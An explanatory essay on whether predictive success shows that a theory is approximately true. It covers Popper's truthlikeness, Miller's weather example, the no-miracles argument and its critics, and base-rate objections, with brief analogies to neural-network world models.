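# Success across many applications as evidence of approximate truth, in science and in AI

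## What do "success" and "approximately true" mean?

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. The best-known argument for it is that these theories are so successful, both at prediction and in practice, that they must have got something right. Philosophers have argued over that inference since the beginnings of modern science, and it now comes up again for AI systems, because machine learning has produced models that also predict well. Both disputes depend heavily on what people mean by "success" and "approximately true".

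Newton's theory of gravity is a short list of statements: every body attracts every other, with a force that grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. An astronomer can use these statements and the planets' present positions to work out where Mars will be next spring, and the answer is very nearly right. To build a neural network that forecasts the weather, engineers supply decades of past measurements, and a training procedure adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers until its output for each day is close to what the weather stations recorded. The forecasts may be good even though nobody writes in an equation for how air moves.

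We can ask whether Newton's statements are true, but the network contains no statements, so we have to ask instead whether anything inside it corresponds to the atmosphere, and how closely.

### Kinds of success

Empirical success covers correct predictions, working applications and correctly performed tasks. Fitting data already in hand is the weakest evidence of approximate truth. Musgrave shows why in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* with an invented example. A scientist guesses that a quantity P depends linearly on a quantity Q. She finds that P is 3 when Q is 0, and 10 when Q is 1. The only straight line through both points is P = 7Q + 3. The formula matches both measurements, but that gives little reason to believe it, because she built it from them.

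Suppose she then measures P at Q = 2 and finds 17. The formula has made a novel prediction, meaning a correct prediction of something she did not use to build it, and this prediction could have failed. On Musgrave's definition, a fact that everyone has known for a century can still be novel for a theory if it played no part in the theory's construction. Similarly, a network with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training examples much as the line reproduces its two points, so engineers test it on data they held back from training.

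Another kind of success is practical application, in which someone acts on a theory and gets the intended result, as when a bridge stands or a drug cures. It can be hard to establish what caused the result. Niiniluoto, a realist, concedes in *Successful science without miracles* that people may dispute whether a treatment caused the recovery that followed it. The last kind, task competence, is doing a job correctly, such as writing a program that runs or finding a route across a city. A system can do this even if no one can name a prediction it got right, so task competence is the furthest from the cases that philosophers of science had in mind.

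Success also comes in degrees. Niiniluoto notes that Newton's theory yields the laws of Kepler and Galileo only approximately. Any record of success is finite, whereas an empirically adequate theory is right about everything observable, tested or not. Musgrave counts two inductive leaps between the record and empirical adequacy. The first is from the examined cases of a regularity to all its cases, and the second is from the regularities scientists have tested to all those the theory implies.

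### Realism, its rivals and the inference between them

Realists claim more than empirical adequacy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, they hold that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, that the entities in them exist, and that we have good reason to believe their main tenets. Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for calculation and don't think it matters whether it describes anything behind the appearances. Cardinal Bellarmine read Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy that way, while Galileo insisted that the planets really orbit the Sun. The physicist Ernst Mach later took a similar view of science in general and thought its aim was economy of thought.

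Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism falls between these. Van Fraassen grants that a theory about electrons is true or false in the ordinary sense. But he holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, which do not have to be true, and that someone can accept a theory as adequate without believing what it says about electrons.

Much of the disagreement between van Fraassen and the realists is about inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. In van Fraassen's example, he hears scratching in the wall and small feet at midnight, his cheese disappears, and he concludes that a mouse has moved in. The comparison with rivals is essential. Musgrave points out that if Martians had put marine fossils on mountain-tops to puzzle us, the fossils would be no surprise, but that is no reason to believe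 in the Martians.

Even with the comparison built in, the inference is not deductively valid, because the best explanation on offer may be false. Musgrave accepts this and concludes only that it is reasonable to believe the best explanation tentatively. Someone who believes in the mouse and later discovers a loose pipe was wrong but not unreasonable. Niiniluoto instead concludes that the best explanation is, for the time being, close to the truth. This is more useful to a realist who expects today's theories to need correction, but it requires a definition of closeness.

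A mouse is observable, so "there is a mouse" is true exactly when "everything observable is as if there were a mouse" is true. With electrons, everything observable could be as if they existed even if they did not. Musgrave argues that a constructive empiricist cannot use inference to the best explanation to conclude only that the best explanation is empirically adequate. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "things look as if it were raining" does not, so that claim cannot be the conclusion of an inference to the best explanation. The constructive empiricist therefore has to do without the inference wherever unobservable things are involved. Musgrave grants that this does not refute constructive empiricism, since van Fraassen can decline to draw such inferences. The no-miracles argument applies the inference to the success of science itself.

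### Why closeness to the truth is hard to define

Few realists think that current theories are exactly true, and the history of science gives them good reason not to. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) opens its argument with a passage from Karl Popper, who wanted to be able to conjecture that Einstein's theory of gravity is false but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Everyday judgements of this kind seem easy. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) compares the claim that the solar system has nine planets with the claim that it has nine billion. It has eight, so both claims are false, but the first is obviously closer to the truth.

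Closeness to the truth differs from probability. The statement "There are zero or more planets" is certain but tells us nothing, while "There are nine planets" is close to the truth even though, given what astronomers know, it has no chance of being true. Niiniluoto therefore distinguishes the two and estimates closeness as an expected value, so a theory that the evidence contradicts can still be estimated as close to the truth.

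In 1963 Popper defined what it means for one theory to be closer to the truth than another. A theory's truth content is the set of its true logical consequences, and its falsity content is the set of its false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and A either has a true consequence that B lacks or lacks a false one that B has. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, also credits John Harris with the result.

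Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the proof in two steps in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A and B both be false.

1. Suppose A has a truth *a* that B lacks. Since A is false, some falsehood *f* follows from it. Then "*a* and *f*" also follows from A, and it is false. It cannot follow from B, because *a* would then follow from B too. So A has gained a falsehood along with its extra truth.
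2. Suppose instead that A avoids a falsehood *g* that follows from B. Take again some falsehood *f* that follows from A. The sentence "if *f* then *g*" counts as true in logic, because *f* is false, and it follows from B, because *g* does. It cannot follow from A, since A would then yield *g* as well. So A has lost a truth along with the falsehood.

For example, let B be "there are nine planets" and let A add the truth that the Sun is a star. The sentence "there are nine planets and the Sun is a star" is false, and it follows from A but not from B. By Popper's definition, A is therefore no closer to the truth than B.

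Popper admitted the mistake. Ignoring falsehoods and comparing only truth contents does not fix it, because any false theory would then count as closer to the truth whenever someone strengthened it, however absurdly. For example, "there are nine planets, all of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

### Miller's weather example

Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors about basic facts instead of counting its consequences. In his toy language, the basic facts are whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy. Suppose the truth is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A, "cold, rainy, windy", has one error and theory B, "cold, dry, still", has three, so A is closer to the truth, as we would expect.

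Miller replied by describing the same weather with different variables. He kept "hot" but replaced "rainy" with "Minnesotan", which means either both hot and rainy or neither. He replaced "windy" with "Arizonan", which means either both hot and windy or neither. Someone who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and vice versa, so no information is lost.

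The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Under theory A the day is cold and rainy, so it is not Minnesotan, and cold and windy, so it is not Arizonan. Under theory B the day is cold and dry, so it is Minnesotan, and cold and still, so it is Arizonan.

| | Hot / rainy / windy | Errors | Hot / Minnesotan / Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes / yes / yes | 0 | yes / yes / yes | 0 |
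| Theory A | no / yes / yes | 1 | no / no / no | 3 |
| Theory B | no / no / no | 3 | no / yes / yes | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, though neither the weather nor either theory has changed. The natural complaint that "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound of simpler facts has no basis in logic, because the definitions work equally well in reverse. A speaker who grew up with Miller's variables would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and find *that* artificial. This is a problem for realists because Newton's theory also has several equivalent formulations with different basic quantities. If its closeness to the truth varied from one formulation to another, that closeness could hardly support realism.

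### Replies

One reply is that some variables really are privileged. Heat, rain and wind are features of the world, "Minnesotan" is an artificial label, and errors count only when they concern real features. The philosopher David Armstrong held that we learn which features are real from developed science. I think most people's instincts are with this reply, but a person who does not yet know which variables are real cannot tell which of two theories is closer to the truth, even with evidence in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests identifying the real features through evidence about which ones enter into genuine causal relations. But if the list of real features comes from our best physics, a realist who uses it to argue that our best physics is approximately true is reasoning in a circle.

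Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, tries to rank theories without privileging one set of variables. Real measurements and forecasts come with margins of error, so he turns the yes-or-no facts into numbers and translates the margins along with the values. His measure of misfit then gives theory A a penalty of 4 and theory B a penalty of 12 in both sets of variables, so the ranking stays the same. But the calculation assumes that the errors in heat, rain and wind are equal in size and independent of one another. Eyre acknowledges that the ranking reverses if one assumes this about Miller's variables instead. The ranking therefore still depends on a choice, now of error margins rather than variables. This is progress when instruments fix those margins, but not in the purely logical puzzle.

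The other main reply makes closeness relative to a purpose. After his definition failed, Popper himself suggested that the solution might be "a relativization to relevant problems", in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Niiniluoto's measure is relative in a related way, since it gives a theory's closeness to a chosen target within a given conceptual framework. A farmer who wants to know whether to irrigate cares about rain, and theory A serves her better. A researcher who asks only whether heat and rain go together gets the right answer from theory B and the wrong one from theory A. Both preferences are reasonable, because on this account "approximately true" is incomplete until someone adds in what respects. The resulting claim can be tested, but it is weaker than what many realists hoped for, because they wanted closeness to depend on the world alone.

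Musgrave thinks the whole project was unnecessary. He argues that "John is six feet tall" is approximately true exactly when "John is six feet tall, give or take an inch" is true. This definition requires only ordinary truth, not a distance from the truth, and ordinary truth does not change when we change variables. But the margin we should allow still depends on our purpose, since an inch of error is acceptable for a doorway and far too much for a prosthetic hip.

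### Accuracy, for things that are not sentences

None of these definitions applies directly to a map, because a map has no negation and nothing follows from it logically until someone puts what it shows into sentences. A map can, however, be accurate in some respects and not in others. A diagram of a city's underground railway shows the order of the stations and the interchanges correctly but badly distorts the distances, so it is accurate for a passenger changing trains but a poor guide for a tourist deciding whether to walk.

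The accuracy of a trained network's outputs is easy to check, for example by comparing a forecast temperature with a thermometer reading. The network may also have a world model, meaning internal structure that encodes the states of its environment and how they change. To call that model accurate, a researcher likewise has to name the quantities, the conditions and the size of error she will tolerate. Miller's problem arises in practice here, because a network's internal numbers come without labels and somebody has to decide what to look for. A network might encode the pressure difference between two cities precisely and the pressure in each city hardly at all. Its world model would then score well if the researcher tested for the difference and badly if she tested for the individual pressures, even though the forecasts were the same.

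## Why would success be surprising if a theory were false?

Physicists use a theory about electrons to predict what a meter will read, and the prediction is correct. If electrons exist and behave roughly as the theory describes, this is unsurprising. If there are no electrons, it is hard to see why calculations about them should keep giving the right reading. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and the no-miracles argument takes its name from that remark. Bastianelli's *Putnam’s no Miracles Argument* reports that Putnam still defended the argument in 2012.

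In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) directed the argument at positivists, who treated theories of electrons, curved space-time or DNA as devices for calculating observations. He thought they could not explain why the devices work, or why Newton's laws follow from Einstein's as a limiting case. That relation between the laws is natural if both men were describing the same gravitational field and Einstein described it better.

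J.J.C. Smart made a similar point in 1968 with an example that Musgrave discusses. A sixteenth-century astronomer believes Copernicus but still calculates with Ptolemy's system, in which the Earth stands still. Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards against the stars. Copernicus explains this by the Earth overtaking Mars on its yearly orbit of the Sun. Ptolemy gets the same effect by moving Mars around a small extra circle, and Musgrave points out that the period he needs for that circle is one year. The astronomer can therefore explain why Ptolemy's false system works, because the circle's period matches that of the Earth's orbit. Someone who regards every theory, including Copernicus's, as a calculating device cannot give this explanation.

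Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, sets out the argument for a single theory T roughly as follows:

1. T is successful.
2. If T were true, its success would be a matter of course.
3. So the truth of T would explain its success.
4. The explanation is a good one.
5. To call the success a miracle is to give no explanation at all.
6. Nothing else available explains it.
7. So we are justified in believing that T is true.

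Lyons himself rejects steps 2 and 6. Many realists replace "true" with "approximately true" throughout, and Musgrave requires only that truth be the best available explanation, not the only one.

### One theory, or science as a whole

We can ask why a particular theory, such as general relativity, predicts so well, or why physicists are so good at finding theories that predict well. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* uses the philosopher E.C. Barnes's names for the arguments that result from these questions, the "miraculous theory argument" and the "miraculous choice argument" respectively. An answer to one question may not answer the other. For example, strict auditions may explain why a company hires excellent pianists, but they don't explain how any of those pianists learned to play.

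Richard Boyd developed the argument about science as a whole into an argument about its methods. As Putnam reports it, Boyd starts from the principles that the terms of a mature science typically refer to real things and that its laws are typically approximately true. Suppose a physicist wants to replace an accepted theory that has begun to make some false predictions. If she believes Boyd's principles, she will consider only new theories from which the old laws follow as approximations. That leaves her far fewer candidates, and if the principles are true, the better candidates are among those she keeps.

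A scientist who believed only that an old theory predicted well would need to preserve its correct predictions, but not its laws. Putnam notes that preserving the laws as well is often the hardest way to keep the predictions. Yet scientists do try to preserve the laws, and Putnam credits this strategy with discoveries such as Neptune and the positron. According to Boyd, the strategy works because the old laws were approximately true.

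Stathis Psillos defends a similar argument. In a passage quoted in Frost-Arnold's *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, he says he wants to explain a general feature of scientific method, its reliability in yielding correct predictions. He calls the argument a "meta-abduction" because scientists already use inference to the best explanation when they conclude that there are electrons, and he uses it again to explain why their inferences turn out so well. Busch (2008) argues in *No new miracles, same old tricks* that this version succeeds only if the older argument about particular theories does, so the evidence for it is no stronger.

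### Why Musgrave counts only novel predictions

It is no surprise that Musgrave's straight line fits the two measurements used to draw it. He applies the same reasoning to a more serious challenge from Nancy Cartwright, who holds that the laws of physics are false and that physicists get correct results by adjusting their other assumptions until the errors cancel. Musgrave illustrates this with the false law "dogs are two-legged". Together with the false assumption "humans are dogs", it implies the true conclusion that humans are two-legged.

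In this example, someone chose the second falsehood because she already knew how many legs humans have, so the correct result is no evidence for either falsehood. But a theorist could not have adjusted her assumptions to fit a fact she did not use. If her theory gets such a fact right, its success needs another explanation, which Musgrave allows is sometimes luck.

He adds that a theory that has made some false predictions is false, so its truth cannot explain its other successes. In such cases, he explains the successes by saying that part of the theory is true. For example, "all swans are white" is false because Australasia has black swans, but European birdwatchers who rely on it do well because "all European swans are white" is true.

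### Are successful theories just the survivors?

Bas van Fraassen's reply to the no-miracles argument is that scientists throw away the theories that fail. He compares this with natural selection and says we should not ask why mice run from their enemies, because species that did not cope with their enemies no longer exist. Theories likewise compete fiercely, and only the successful ones survive.

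Jarrett Leplin answered with an analogy to Wimbledon finalists. The tournament is so hard that we should expect its finalists to be great players, but the selection does not explain why these two play so well, since they got through because they were already great. Similarly, strict testing explains why we have successful theories, but not what makes each of them succeed. Philip Kitcher objected that van Fraassen's Darwinism is shallow even as biology, since biologists also want to know which features of an organism help it survive.

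*The Coincidentalist Reply* defends van Fraassen by denying that we need the missing explanation. In its example, a customer asks a company for a genuine psychic, picks a number from 000 to 999 at random, and gets 137. A woman called Clara, who has had no hint of the number, sends a message saying it is 137. The customer is impressed until he learns that the company asked 100,000 people to guess, discarded everyone who was wrong, and picked Clara at random from the rest. About a hundred of the 100,000 would have been right by luck alone.

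The company admits that it was bound to find someone with the right number, but objects that the customer hasn't explained how *Clara* knew it. He still wants his money back, and most people would agree with him. He had no reason beforehand to think Clara more likely to be psychic than the others, so the fact that the company picked her is no evidence about whether it supplies psychics. The coincidentalist similarly argues that a particular theory's success may be an extraordinary coincidence, since nothing we need to explain rules this out.

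This works only if the pool may contain many false theories that would pass the tests, and if the tests do not strongly favour true ones. Realists object that scientists have often had only one or two serious candidates. The coincidentalist replies that the list is short because scientists also demand simplicity and fit with accepted theories. Realists, the coincidentalist adds, may not assume in this debate that such demands lead to truth. Many other theories, including ones nobody has thought of, might fit the data equally well.

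The reply only partly succeeds. Theories that nobody has thought of are a reason to suspect that a successful theory may be false. But Clara's success was unsurprising because 100,000 people actually guessed. If only three people had guessed and one had been right, the number of others who could have guessed would not make that success less surprising.

Novel predictions create a further difficulty. If the customer picks a second number and Clara gets that right too, he should reconsider, since a guesser has only one chance in a thousand of doing so. The philosopher James Robert Brown makes this point against van Fraassen, arguing that most species could not survive a radical change of environment, whereas scientists adopt theories that go on to make correct novel predictions more often than they would by chance.

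The coincidentalist can treat each new test as another round of elimination and ask Brown to count the theories whose novel predictions failed. She can also suggest that testing favours empirically adequate theories. Suppose a club admits only rich people. That policy explains why so many of its members have won large lotteries, although being rich does not explain how any one of them won. Similarly, a bias towards empirically adequate theories could explain science's good record even if, as she concedes for the sake of argument, it does not properly explain any one theory's success.

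Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, gives empiricists a similar answer. They can believe that the world's structure lets scientific method produce working theories, whether or not those theories are true. He points out that this assumes less about the world than realism does. A realist will still want to know what kind of structure would have that effect, but she is now asking about science's skill at choosing theories rather than about general relativity. *The Coincidentalist Reply* concludes that the whole debate should shift to that skill.

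### Does empirical adequacy explain success?

Some critics do offer explanations for a particular theory's success. The simplest is that the theory predicts well because it is empirically adequate. Musgrave thinks this is circular, because he takes the theory's empirical adequacy to be the fact that needs explaining.

Lyons starts from a different fact, that scientists have so far confirmed the theory's predictions when they tested them. Empirical adequacy also covers untested predictions, and a theory can be successful without being empirically adequate, or the reverse. An imprecise instrument may seem to confirm a prediction that is slightly wrong, and a faulty one may seem to refute a prediction that is right. So Lyons is correct that "T is empirically adequate" does not restate "T has been successful".

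Even if all of a theory's predictions are true, that does not necessarily explain why the tested ones are. Peter Lipton asked how the truth of untested predictions could help to explain the truth of tested ones. Lyons replies that Lipton has misdescribed what needs explaining, because a success is a confirmed prediction, and a confirmed prediction need not be true. But Lipton's question still applies in the ordinary case, where the confirmed predictions are true. If every train on a line has run on time this year, the claim that trains on this line are always punctual goes beyond that record, but it tells a passenger very little about why they are punctual.

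Van Fraassen holds that a theory succeeds because certain observable regularities hold. He is willing to leave those regularities unexplained, since even realists have to leave some unexplained. Realists agree that explanation must end somewhere, but they think he stops too early.

Restricting the argument to novel predictions does not help realists. Lyons points out that an empirically adequate theory gets every prediction about observable things right, including those nobody had thought of when the theory was written. Empirical adequacy therefore explains novel success at least as well as truth does.

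### As if the theory were true

A more ambitious rival explanation is that the theory succeeds because the world behaves *as if* the theory were true. Leplin named this position "surrealism", short for "surrogate realism". Musgrave thinks it only restates that the theory is empirically adequate, and so no more explains the theory's success than "things look as if it were raining" explains wet streets.

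Lyons thinks surrealists can make a stronger claim, that the mechanisms a theory describes would, if they existed, produce the same observable results as the real ones. This claim is about what lies behind the appearances, though it doesn't specify what is there. Ptolemy's system is a fair example, since planets moving on his circles would look much as the real planets do. It also shows the limits of the idea, because we understand why the appearances match only once Copernicus tells us the real arrangement.

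Kyle Stanford proposed that a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Musgrave objects that the explanation must include the content of the true theory. For example, Ptolemy's extra circles have a one-year period because the Earth takes a year to go around the Sun, and Stanford's explanation leaves this out.

Lyons also disputes the assumption that we should expect a true theory to succeed. An astronomer cannot predict where Mars will be next spring from Newton's law of gravity alone. She has to add the positions and masses of the bodies involved, and if she adds false figures, she will get a false prediction from a true law. Since there are far more ways to get such additions wrong than right, Lyons concludes that a true theory is more likely to fail than to succeed. This treats all possible additions as equally likely, but astronomers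 measure masses and positions carefully rather than picking them at random. Lyons would reply that if we count on scientists to keep only the additions that lead to success, we have assumed the success we wanted to explain. That reply is fair when scientists choose an addition because it rescues a prediction, but less so when they have measured it independently.

Lyons's case against approximate truth is harder to answer. According to Lyons, if we changed the electron's charge by even one part in a billion billion and left the rest of present-day physics alone, the resulting theory would predict that matter repels matter and no universe forms. The altered theory is extremely close to the original by any ordinary standard, yet it fails completely. A realist can answer that a theory has to be close to the truth in the respects that matter for its predictions, in this case the balance between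 electron and proton charges. But if she decides which respects matter by looking at which theories succeed, she can no longer use approximate truth to explain their success.

Lyons ends by favouring "modest surrealism", because many past theories that he considers false, and not even empirically adequate, still made novel predictions that came true. On this view, a successful theory's mechanisms would, if real, produce all the relevant phenomena observed so far and some not yet observed. This fits every successful theory in history, mainly because it is such a weak claim. It does not specify which future observations the theory will get right, and Lyons accepts that this vagueness may be a weakness, though he thinks approximate truth shares it. Modest surrealism also builds the past successes into the explanation, so it is closer to restating them than the stronger version was.

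### Would scientists accept this explanation?

Putnam, Boyd and Psillos present realism as the same kind of explanation that scientists give. Frost-Arnold therefore judges it by scientists' standards. He argues that scientists usually reject an explanation that neither predicts anything new nor unifies facts that seemed unrelated, even when they have no better one.

The standard joke example of an empty explanation is Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A real example comes from the biologist Hans Driesch, who found that halves of a sea urchin embryo could each grow into a complete, smaller urchin. He concluded that a non-physical factor, which he called an entelechy, directs the growth of living things. His critics pointed out that this idea led to no new testable claims. Driesch agreed, and most of his contemporaries rejected the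 idea. By contrast, when Le Verrier and Adams proposed an unseen planet to explain the odd motion of Uranus, other astronomers could look for it, and they accepted Neptune once they had seen it.

Frost-Arnold thinks realism is more like the entelechy than like Neptune. If a physicist adds "and this theory is approximately true" to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, she can predict nothing that she could not predict before. Realists can predict success in new applications, but so can anyone who believes the generalisation "mature theories are successful", just as anyone who believes "opium makes people sleepy" can predict its effect on the next patient without positing a dormitive virtue. The same generalisation already unifies the successes of physics, chemistry and biology, so realism does not unify them further.

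He also considers whether realists could predict that scientists will rarely replace successful theories with radically different ones. Realists would also have to assume that scientists hardly ever abandon an approximately true theory, which is doubtful. And since scientists prefer small changes, we should expect radical replacements to be rare whether or not realism is true.

Boyd's version is less vulnerable to this complaint because it connects the success of theories with the separate fact that scientists do well by preserving old laws as approximations. A preference for small changes explains why the old laws survive, but not why the theories that preserve them go on to predict well. Frost-Arnold allows that realists can either deny that philosophers must use only the methods of scientists, or give up the general explanation of science's success and defend particular inferences, such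 as those to the existence of electrons and genes, one at a time.

### The charge of circularity

Arthur Fine and Larry Laudan object that the argument relies on the kind of inference its critics reject. Van Fraassen and other critics doubt that inference to the best explanation leads to the truth about things nobody can observe. The realist replies that we should believe our theories are true because their truth best explains their success. But this is another inference to the best explanation about things nobody can observe, so someone who distrusts such inferences about quarks has no reason to trust this one. The problem is most obvious in Psillos's version, which concludes that such inferences are reliable.

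Psillos replies, in his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*, that an argument can be circular in two ways. It may include its conclusion among its premises, which makes it worthless, as when someone argues that a witness is honest because the witness is honest. Or it may use a rule of inference to conclude that the rule is reliable, without stating this as a premise. Psillos thinks the second kind can be acceptable. We cannot defend the basic rules of deductive logic without using deductive logic, but few people think we should therefore stop reasoning deductively. On his view, a reliable rule can give us justified beliefs even if we have not first proved it reliable.

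Bad rules can pass the same test. Suppose a gambler's rule is that whatever has failed so far will work next time. The rule has always failed him, so he applies it to itself and concludes that it will work next time. He has not assumed his conclusion as a premise either. Psillos can say that we have plenty of evidence against the gambler's rule and none against inference to the best explanation, which works well when we infer the presence of mice or burst pipes. But van Fraassen accepts inferences about things like mice. He doubts the method where nobody can check the answer by looking.

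Musgrave avoids the problem by making the disputed principle an explicit premise. The principle is that it is reasonable to believe that the best available explanation of any fact is true. His argument is then deductively valid, and it is not circular, because its conclusion is about a particular theory and not the principle. But a critic who rejects the principle can reject the premise. Dieks sees a consensus forming that the argument can reassure people who are already realists but cannot refute an empiricist, and cites later papers by Psillos, among others.

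## How probable does success make a theory's approximate truth?

Even if very few false theories succeed, most successful theories could still be false, because false theories might far outnumber approximately true ones. This is a difficulty for the no-miracles argument. Similarly, very few people who don't play professional basketball are over two metres tall, but most people over that height aren't professional players, because professional players are so rare.

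Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, lets us work out what the answer depends on. Let T be "the theory is approximately true" and S be "the theory is successful", and read P(T | S) as "the probability of T given S". Then:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

- P(T) is the probability that the theory is approximately true before anyone tests it. For a theory picked at random from some group, this is the base rate, meaning the share of approximately true theories in that group.
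- P(S | T) is the probability that an approximately true theory succeeds. Realists think it is high.
- P(S | not T) is the probability that a theory succeeds without being even approximately true. Realists think it is so low that such a success would be a "miracle".
- P(T | S) is what we want to know, the probability that a successful theory is approximately true.

The expression in square brackets adds up the two ways in which a theory can succeed, so it is the overall probability of success.

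### The base-rate objection

Suppose that approximately true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, which is roughly what a realist would say, and that 1% of 1,000 candidate theories are approximately true. Then nine of the ten approximately true theories succeed, and so do 99 of the 990 false ones. Nine of the 108 successful theories are approximately true, so success raises the probability that a theory is approximately true from 1% to about 8%. A successful theory is still eleven times as likely to be false as approximately true.

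In his 2000 book *Hume's Problem*, Colin Howson accused realists of the base-rate fallacy, which doctors commit when they treat a positive test result as a diagnosis without considering how common the disease is. In the usual example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill, so a patient who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. When researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School for this probability, the most common answer was 95%.

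*Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) turns the objection into a dilemma. If realists can find out what share of our theories is approximately true, they must have some other way of recognising true theories, and they no longer need the no-miracles argument. If they cannot, they have to assume that the share is fairly large, which an anti-realist will not grant. *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (Howson, 2013) concludes that there is no realistic hope of reviving the argument.

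### Theories that scientists have already selected

In the medical example, the patient is a random member of the public. But doctors usually test people who already have symptoms and are therefore much more likely to be ill. *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* (Henderson 2017) argues that scientists don't pick theories at random either, so the share of true theories among all possible theories is the wrong base rate.

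This is a good reason to reject the figure of 1%, but it doesn't establish a different figure. Scientists might be ten times better than chance at choosing approximately true theories. But if only one in a million theories chosen at random were approximately true, only one in a hundred thousand of the theories scientists chose would be.

Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, narrows the group further, saying that realists are committed only to well-established theories, those that scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on. He compares their argument to the claim that most chefs with three Michelin stars trained at leading cooking schools, because that would best explain their success. The claim is only about three-star chefs, so the share of all chefs who trained at such schools is irrelevant.

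Magnus and Callender had considered this move and called the sample biased because scientists choose theories partly for their success. Devitt replies that there is no bias in sampling the very theories the claim is about. He is right, but if every well-established theory is successful, true or not, then P(S | T) and P(S | not T) are both 1, and by Bayes's theorem the probability that a successful theory is true is just the base rate. So success can no longer help us tell the true theories in this group from the false ones. Devitt denies only that realists have committed this particular fallacy. He accepts that they have not adequately supported the claim that most of these theories are true, whereas we could check the equivalent claim about the chefs by reading their CVs.

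*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a conference abstract, also defends the realist, arguing that nobody can neglect a base rate they have no access to. But without the base rate, the realist still can't say how probable a theory's success makes its approximate truth, just as a doctor who doesn't know how rare a disease is can't tell a patient how likely she is to have it after a positive test.

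Psillos argues that we may sometimes ignore a low base rate even when we know it. He says the rarity of true theories should not count against a successful one, because truth explains success and falsity does not. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers that illness likewise explains a positive test and health does not, yet no reputable epidemiologist would declare a patient ill when her chance of being ill is 2%. Psillos seems to have no grounds for accepting this reasoning about theories while rejecting it about patients.

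### Estimating the base rate from a field's record

Suppose that students who prepared for an exam pass 90% of the time and students who didn't pass 10% of the time. If 30% of the class passes, the teacher can work out that about a quarter of them prepared, without asking anyone. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 that realists estimate the base rate in the same way. They would count how often theories in a field succeed when scientists test them, including the theories that failed, and then calculate:

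P(T) = [success rate − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)]

If the field's success rate is 0.3, and approximately true theories still succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, the base rate of approximately true theories is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are approximately true and 225 of those succeed, while 75 of the 750 false ones succeed. A successful theory therefore has a probability of 225/300, or 0.75, of being approximately true. Realism about the successful theories is reasonable even though most theories in the field fail. Dawid and Hartmann showed that this probability exceeds one half if the field's success rate is more than twice the rate at which false theories succeed.

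In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Nyström (2025) defends the method. He points out that two people who start with different expectations about a field's success rate will come to agree as scientists test more theories. But when the evidence is a single successful theory, a sceptic can always start with a probability low enough to outweigh it.

But the two people agree only on the success rate. To agree on how probable it is that a successful theory is approximately true, they also have to accept the same figure for how often false theories succeed, and that probability depends heavily on the figure. In the table, the field's success rate stays at 0.3 and approximately true theories still succeed with probability 0.9.

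| Probability that a false theory succeeds | Implied base rate | Probability of approximate truth after success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

If false theories succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%, the probability that a successful theory is approximately true falls from 0.75 to 0.23, even though the field's record is the same. If false theories succeed 30% of the time, that is enough to account for the whole record.

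Dyck gives a reason to expect one of the higher figures. A false theory picked at random would almost certainly fail, but scientists discard obviously bad ideas before testing them, and the false theories that remain are more likely to succeed. Henderson hopes this selection raises the base rate, but it also makes success weaker evidence of truth.

The success rate is also hard to determine. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that physicists disagreed and changed their minds. Nyström replies that a realist needs only a rough range, not an exact count. A rough range would be enough if false theories rarely succeeded, but in the middle of the table even a small error changes the conclusion.

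### Should a field's past successes count for a new theory?

In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) doubts that a field's record is much evidence about its next theory. As Nyström reports the argument, Boge imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have had some success. A new forecaster arrives, and we know only that she also talks about the weather. Boge thinks we are free to doubt her until we learn whether she shares the others' methods. Similarly, the success of Newton's theory and of special relativity did not show that general relativity would be right where its predictions differed from theirs.

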